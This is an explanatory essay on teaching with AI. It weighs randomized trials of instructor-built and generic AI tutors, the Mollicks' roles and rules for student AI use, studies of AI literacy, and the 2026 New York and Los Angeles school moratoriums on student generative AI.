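The trial detected no change in engagement, measured by records such as attendance and homework completion, or in satisfaction, measured by official course evaluations. The intervals are wide enough to include modest changes in either direction. In a separate survey, students who said the AI aids had improved their experience outnumbered those who said the opposite by 16 to 1, but only about 41% of students responded.

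#### Who took part, and with what help

The instructors were volunteers. The research team recruited a lead investigator at each site, who then recruited colleagues. Most of the people who wrote the paper also designed AI tools for the study, so many participants were academics with a stake in the question. All the instructors had taught their course before, and none had built AI into it systematically.

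They also had far more help than most teachers can expect. The team held video meetings every two months, ran two in-person workshops, provided sample prompts and technical support, and developed a platform with Google for running the tools. Instructors in the waiting group got the same support, so training alone can't explain the gain. But the result shows what keen instructors can do with expert help, and a teacher working alone with a blueprint might do worse.

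#### What the result means for the Mollicks' argument

The trial supports the claim that instructors can build AI tools that help their own students. It didn't test the Mollicks' prompts, though some of the tools resembled them. The study was too small to show whether role play, tutoring or something else produced the gain.

The study also did not compare instructor-built tools with centrally built ones. The waiting classes carried on as before, presumably with students using ChatGPT as they liked. Li and colleagues nevertheless credit their result to bottom-up design, because earlier trials of generic or centrally designed tools had found harm. That explanation is plausible, but those trials also differed from theirs in subject, students, tools and tests. A direct test would randomly assign similar classes to either a centrally built tool or one built by their instructor, with the same model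 and support.

### Trials of generic and centrally built tools

One of the earlier trials is the Turkish high-school experiment that Ethan Mollick described in his newsletter. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, compared plain GPT-4, a tutor version of it, and ordinary textbooks and notes. Nearly 1,000 students took part, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *Without Guardrails, Generative AI Can Harm Education*. During practice, while they had the AI, students with plain GPT-4 did 48% better than those with textbooks, and students with the tutor did 127% better. On the exam, students who had used plain GPT-4 scored 17% lower than those with textbooks, and the tutor version removed that drop.

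The tutor version used input from teachers and gave hints instead of answers, much as the Mollicks recommend. It prevented the harm, but students did no better on the exam, even though they did better in practice. Because students got the teachers' input and the hints together, the experiment can't show the effect of each. It does support the rule never to ask students whether they understand, since those who used AI overestimated how much they had learned.

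A tutor built into a university course can also do harm. Li and colleagues count *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement*, a randomized trial by Liu, Sweet and colleagues (2026), among the major studies with negative results, and cite it as an example of top-down deployment. The trial took place at a university, so it is closer to Li and colleagues' own trial than the Turkish experiment is.

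However, other trials found gains from tools that students' own instructors hadn't designed. In *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025) gave some of 334 university students an AI tutor while they prepared for an exam with prize money or other incentives. Access raised scores by 0.23 SD compared with a textbook alone. Students with unrestricted access did better than those who had to read on their own first, which suggests that more guardrails don't always help.

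Google's tutoring model also did well in British schools. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (Google's LearnLM Team and Eedi, 2025) reports a trial with 165 students at five secondary schools. Students who had worked with the AI solved 66.2% of new problems on later topics, compared with 60.7% for those who had worked only with human tutors. But expert tutors checked every message the AI drafted, so the trial doesn't show how well it would have taught unsupervised.

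The design of an exercise may therefore matter more than who designs it. Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues reach a similar view in *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, based on an experiment with math practice. The most encouraging results on a delayed test came when students used the AI within a routine that required them to master each step, though even these results were only marginally significant. Both instructors and companies can build such routines.

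#### Custom homework against plain ChatGPT

Bray reports an experiment that comes closer to isolating the value of an instructor's own prompt. He and his colleague Sébastien Martin gave randomly chosen students their homework through a custom chatbot that contained the questions, answers and teaching instructions. The others got the same questions in an ordinary file and could use plain ChatGPT. In the elective class, the custom chatbot raised scores on the next four-point quiz by 0.16 points, or 0.23 SD. In the compulsory class, the gain was only 0.05 points and could easily have been chance, although those students spent about ten minutes longer on each assignment.

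This supports customization, at least for students who chose the course. But one enthusiastic instructor designed the tools. He had also allowed ChatGPT on his quizzes the year before, so the scores may partly reflect skill at using AI.

Bray also offered each AI assignment in a plain version and a creative one. In one creative version, the Sphinx threatened to kill students who couldn't solve her data-analysis riddles, while Oedipus helped them. Students picked the plain version three-quarters of the time. The creative versions didn't become more popular when students wrote the stories themselves, and Bray dropped them.

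The Mollicks like this sort of invention, and their goal-setting exercise has students advise Hamlet or Odysseus. An exercise on filtering a table doesn't need a Sphinx, but a negotiation exercise needs an opponent, so the finding doesn't count against role play in general. Popularity also doesn't show how much students learned. Still, an instructor short of time should probably get the plain version working before adding a mythological theme.

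### The teacher's time

The obvious objection is that teachers would be doing a software company's work for nothing. Testing alone takes over two hours if a teacher plays a 15-minute simulation three times each as a strong, a struggling and an uncooperative student. That is before any revisions, and the teacher may have to start again when the model changes. Even with the support provided in the 19-university trial, one instructor never released the planned tool because it wasn't accurate enough and there was no time to fix it. Nine of the 25 instructors interviewed described technical trouble or repeated adjustments.

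Mollick and Mollick reply that the work is voluntary and that instructors can decide how much to take on. This protects teachers from being ordered to build chatbots, but it leaves students dependent on whether their instructor has time to build them. Part-time teachers with several courses would have the least time.

AI can also save teachers time. Bray moved most of his programming instruction into AI homework, which freed about 12 hours of class. He filled those hours with new AI activities, which he also had to design. In the 19-university trial, every instructor in the waiting group introduced their tool the following term, so these volunteers evidently thought it was worth the effort.

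A school that wants instructors to build AI exercises should count the work as course development and either pay them for it or reduce their teaching load while they do it. Colleagues who teach the same course can share one tested prompt and adapt the examples. If a school can't offer any of this, a well-tested outside tool that teachers can adjust is a reasonable second choice, and the evidence doesn't show that it would be worse.

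## AI literacy and the dispute over banning AI

Even a well-tested AI exercise will sometimes give a student a wrong answer, and the student has to notice. This takes AI literacy, the knowledge of what AI systems can and cannot do, how to use them, and how to check and question their output. In *Assigning AI*, Mollick and Mollick (2023) want students to learn about AI while using it to learn a subject. They want students to remain the "human in the loop", the person who checks the AI's work before relying on it.

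### Seven roles for AI

The paper describes seven roles that an instructor can give to AI, each with its own risk:

| Role | What the AI does | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Mentor | Gives feedback on work | Students accept flawed feedback |
| Tutor | Teaches directly | Hallucinations, uneven knowledge |
| Coach | Prompts students to reflect | Wrong tone, bad advice |
| Teammate | Offers a group other viewpoints | Hallucinations, clashes with the group |
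| Student | Receives explanations from the student | Hallucinations, pointless arguments |
| Simulator | Sets up scenes for practice | Wrong level of realism |
| Tool | Carries out tasks | "Outsourcing thinking, rather than work" |

The pair give AI as a tool only a paragraph and no sample prompt, although they call it "in many ways the most exciting use of AI". They leave the details to instructors because the tasks vary so much between classes.

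Whether a student is outsourcing thinking or just work depends on what the course teaches. In the AI 101 for Teachers talk, Ethan Mollick said that his entrepreneurship students now have to produce working programs even if they can't code. Coding is just work in his course because he is teaching them to start a company. A student who had AI write the code in an introductory programming course would be outsourcing the thinking. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan draws a similar line in *How AI Is Changing Higher Education* (Mounk, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025), a forum in the Chronicle of Higher Education. Elementary schools kept teaching arithmetic after calculators arrived, but college calculus students use calculators because arithmetic is incidental to the course. Instructors have to decide what counts as thinking in each course before telling students what they may give to AI.

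### Four rules for students

The talk's four rules for students, presumably Lilach Mollick's, are:

1. Students are responsible for checking the AI's facts.
2. AI isn't a person and doesn't know the student, even if it feels like one.
3. The more context students provide, the more useful the answers will be.
4. The student is in charge, and should question the output and change direction or stop if the conversation goes in circles.

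The advice about context makes AI more useful, and the other rules are there to stop students from trusting it too much.

AI affects homework in every class, but the pair said in the talk that not every class needs to be a discussion about AI, just as a class that uses computers needn't discuss computers. A history teacher, for example, has to find out how AI affects a history essay and change the assignment, but doesn't have to explain how language models work or lead a debate on their ethics. Students need to have that discussion somewhere, but they don't need to repeat it in every subject.

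The Mollicks admitted that it wasn't clear whose job the discussion was. It won't happen if every teacher assumes a colleague is handling it. According to New York City Public Schools' *A Note from Chancellor Samuels*, all high school students in the city must now complete two 45-minute modules this school year, on how AI works, data privacy and bias, and appropriate uses in school. The Mollicks' rule of thumb is that a teacher needs about ten hours with AI to learn its strengths and limits, so 90 minutes can be little more than an introduction. Associated Press' *NYC, the nation's largest school system, bans AI for students* (2026) reports that at least 37 states have official guidance on AI, but there is no single definition of AI literacy and no consensus on how to teach it.

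### Whether practice teaches judgment

*Assigning AI* ends by saying that students can begin to understand the implications of AI only by using it firsthand. Even if that is true, students who use AI a lot may not learn to judge it well. Two studies from late 2026 give reason to doubt that they will, though neither measured judgment directly.

*Who Is Doing the Thinking?* (Shakiba and Chaffey, 2026) classified 962 prompts recorded by 105 first-year students in a University of Sydney software engineering course, based only on what the student contributed to each prompt. The course allowed AI and taught students how to use it. In 15.8% of prompts the student contributed nothing, such as when they pasted in the assignment or just wrote "fix it". In another 23.6% the student explored alternative designs, which the researchers ranked as the deepest kind of contribution. So most students weren't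 simply handing over their work.

However, only 5.3% of prompts combined a request with the conditions the result had to meet, although the course had taught this several times. Shakiba and Chaffey suspect that the students didn't know enough about the subject. A student can't tell an AI what a database must do without knowing what makes a database suitable. Judging from the prompts alone, though, some students may have known enough and not bothered. Pure delegation made up 15% of prompts in the first recorded week and 19% in the last. There is no sign that ten weeks of practice reduced it, but the tasks also changed over the semester.

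Fan and Liu (2026), in *Generative artificial intelligence prompting strategies among Chinese university students across academic tasks*, surveyed 234 students, most of whom thought they were good at prompting. About 70% were confident that they could adjust a prompt when the output contained errors or bias. Yet the students reported using much the same strategies for a research assignment as for inventing a workshop title and slogan. Of the four strategies compared, they differed between the tasks only in how much they specified the output format. The survey relied on self-reports, so students may be better or worse at prompting than they think.

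Practice alone probably isn't enough, because a beginner who can't tell which facts look suspicious will find it hard to follow the rule about checking them. Students need to know something about the subject first. People who want to keep AI away from younger children make much the same argument.

### From the 2023 blocks to the 2026 moratoriums

School districts began banning ChatGPT within weeks of its release. Mills Rodrigo (2026), in *America’s Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums*, reports that Los Angeles banned it in December 2022 and New York City blocked it on school devices and networks in January 2023. Seattle, Baltimore and Oakland soon followed. By May 2023 New York's schools chancellor, David Banks, was ready to "embrace" ChatGPT's potential, and in August the Los Angeles superintendent said his district was considering a more permissive policy.

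In March 2026 New York proposed guidelines that sorted uses of AI by risk, using traffic-light colors. Almost all student use was yellow, which left the decision to individual teachers. This resembled the Mollicks' approach, and many parents objected. Bamberger, in *NYC parents tell Mayor Mamdani*, reports that campaigners delivered a petition with more than 2,200 signatures for a two-year moratorium, citing risks to privacy, cognitive development, creativity and the environment. Haimson, in *Please enact a two-year moratorium on the use of generative AI*, also wanted the city to stop signing contracts for AI products and suspend the products students were already using. In June, 29 of the 51 City Council members asked for an immediate pause until the city had developed safeguards with public and expert input, according to ArcaMax. The new chancellor, Kamar Samuels, conceded that the draft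 had "missed the mark".

On September 2, 2026, New York City announced a one-year moratorium on generative AI for students through eighth grade, nearly 600,000 children. *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First* (NYC Mayor's Office, 2026) lists exceptions for students with disabilities and multilingual learners, who can keep the tools they need, and for up to 50,000 high school students, who can use one of five approved products under a teacher's supervision. Companion chatbots are banned in every grade.

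Mayor Zohran Mamdani and Samuels gave their reasons at a press conference, which the city transcribed in *Mayor Mamdani Holds Press Conference To Make Education Announcement With Chancellor Samuels* (NYC Mayor's Office, 2026). Samuels argued that children learn by struggling with hard problems, such as sounding out a word or solving for *x*, and that AI takes away that struggle. Mamdani said he had yet to see a study showing benefits in elementary or middle school, apart from research paid for by companies that stand to profit.

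Los Angeles went further the same day. Dale (2026), in *LAUSD students barred from AI use*, reports that the district surprised its board members by blocking generative AI on district devices for all roughly 378,000 students. Until then, students aged 13 and over could use approved tools after a lesson on digital citizenship.

Some campaigners want longer bans. Chicago school board candidates have been signing a pledge for a three-year moratorium, according to Axios' *AI backlash comes to the classroom* (2026). Fairplay, a children's advocacy group, is asking for five years (*Welcoming LA Schools’ Ban on Student GenAI Use on School Devices*, 2026). Most American districts still allow students some use of AI.

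It is too early to know whether the new bans have helped students. A New York advisory group will make recommendations in April 2027, but the moratorium covers almost every student through eighth grade, so the city can't compare them with similar students in its own schools who kept using AI.

### Lilach Mollick's position on bans

The texts Lilach Mollick co-wrote are milder than the usual argument against bans. *Assigning AI* lets educators decide whether and how to use its exercises, and tells instructors who assign AI to let students opt out. In the talk, Mollick and her co-author present permitting and forbidding AI as choices for the instructor. They end by asking teachers to experiment "before deciding whether you want to use it or ban it", so a teacher who bans AI after using it for ten hours has still followed their advice.

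The stronger statements are Ethan Mollick's, not Lilach Mollick's. He told Sarlin and Kornell that "just saying no" is a bad answer, right after saying that schools could be deliberate and didn't have to use AI everywhere. He is also the Mollick who speaks in The New York Times' *Don't ban ChatGPT in schools. Teach with it*.

A district-wide ban still conflicts with her position because it takes the decision away from instructors. The conflict is clearest in Los Angeles, where the ban includes high school students. New York's policy is closer to her view than it looks. The Mollicks demonstrated their prompts with a twelfth-grade essay on Macbeth and an eleventh-grade economics lesson, so they weren't proposing chatbots for young children. New York's teachers can also keep using AI to plan lessons. Some of the high school pilots resemble the Mollicks' exercises. In the pilot with Playlab,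 for instance, students examine AI output for bias and faulty reasoning.

### The case against a blanket ban

The case against a blanket ban, which the pair make mostly in the talk, has four premises:

1. Students use AI anyway.
2. Schools can't effectively police its use.
3. Students will need to know how to use AI.
4. Guided use is better than unguided use.

Most college students do use AI anyway. In the Chronicle forum, Avinash Collis cites estimates that around 90% of them use it for coursework. But as Mamdani said of AI in schools, technology being everywhere "doesn't mean that it belongs everywhere". Home use does matter for homework, however. Dale reports that Los Angeles cannot stop students from using AI for schoolwork on their own devices unless they sign in with a school account. Graded homework there is therefore as open to AI use as before, and teachers still have to redesign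 it.

How well a school can police AI depends on where students are working. In a supervised exam, a teacher can enforce a ban without an AI detector. On school devices, filtering software can block sites it classifies as AI tools. Blocking AI inside other products, such as Google Search, Canva and PowerPoint, is harder (Klein, 2026, *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything*). Los Angeles told students not to interact with the AI summaries in search results, but they can hardly avoid reading them. New York is switching off the AI features in more than 38 programs and dropping any product that doesn't allow this.

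Kelly Clancy, who leads a New York parents' group, told Klein that it is "a lazy argument" to give up on a ban because AI is in everything. She is right about lessons, though the Mollicks' premise holds at home. An imperfect filter still keeps chatbots out of most lessons, and a large district can push companies to provide an off switch.

The claim that students will need AI skills is weakest for young children. A six-year-old in 2026 won't finish high school until about 2038, and skills with particular tools go out of date quickly. *Assigning AI* advises readers to use GPT-4 because no other model could reliably follow its prompts, and warns that Bing may argue when corrected. Neither tip is much use now. The four rules are still far more useful, but a teenager can learn them without having used a chatbot since first grade. Mamdani compared AI to a stove, which a six-year-old is too young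 to use but a 16-year-old can learn to use safely.

The linguist Emily Bender rejects the premise altogether. She writes in the forum that talk of prompting as an essential skill comes from technology companies desperate to recover their investment. The companies' interest in saying this doesn't make it false. Collis argues that students who don't use AI are already at a disadvantage to classmates who do. New York accepts a version of the premise for older students, who can use AI in career programs under a teacher's supervision.

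The claim about guided use has the best evidence, but that evidence doesn't rule out a ban. In the Turkish high school trial, a guided tutor prevented the harm that plain GPT-4 caused, yet students learned no more with it than with textbooks. Guidance is worthwhile if students would otherwise use AI without it. But a school can also offer lessons without AI, and the trial gives no reason to think those students would learn less. Students in the 19-university trial did make gains, but they were adults who already had basic skills. A child who is still learning to read has much less knowledge to check an AI's answers against.

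Guidance also takes staff time. In an NPR/Ipsos poll that Axios cites, 55% of teachers said students mostly use AI as a shortcut to avoid work, and more than half said their school had given them no guidance on handling it. If a school leaves everything to instructors without helping them, many students will use AI without guidance. Stanford SCALE's *Schools Ban AI For Students While Teachers Get It Free* summarises a review of AI tutoring that found the strongest results where AI supported human tutors. In two of the trials, 40% to 47% of students never opened the AI platform.

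These objections justify a temporary ban in the early grades much better than one that includes high schools. A ban also has drawbacks. Janice Jackson, who used to run Chicago's public schools, told Axios that schools shouldn't throw out technology that helps students with special needs or those learning English. New York's exceptions deal with much of this problem.

### Ethical objections

Some people object to AI for reasons unrelated to how well it teaches. Companies trained their models on large numbers of books and articles, mostly without asking the authors. They also relied on workers, some of them poorly paid, to rate and filter the models' output. Higher test scores do not address the concerns of a teacher who believes these practices were wrong.

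The Mollicks address some of these concerns. *Assigning AI* warns that models can pick up racial, gender and political biases from their training, and that companies may use whatever students type to train future models, so students should share only what they are comfortable sharing. The Mollicks set aside "the ethics by which AI systems are trained", which would include copyright and labour, but they tell instructors to consider such questions before using AI and to teach students about them. In the talk, they mention the debate over training data and then say that "this tool is out there". That does not answer someone who thinks the companies built it unfairly, though the Mollicks do leave instructors to decide whether using it is acceptable.

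Schools can do more about privacy than about the other problems. In New York, state law requires every vendor to sign an agreement on how it will handle student data. The city reviews products for privacy and security, but New York City Public Schools says it is still building the capacity to check them for bias and for whether they help students learn. A school can't change how a company trained its model, so it can only choose another product or do without.

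Students who object usually can't make that choice for a whole class, so the opt-out matters most to them. The opt-out is fair only if they get an alternative that teaches the same thing. For the negotiation exercise, a classmate could play the other side. For an exercise in finding an AI's mistakes, the teacher could write the flawed text.
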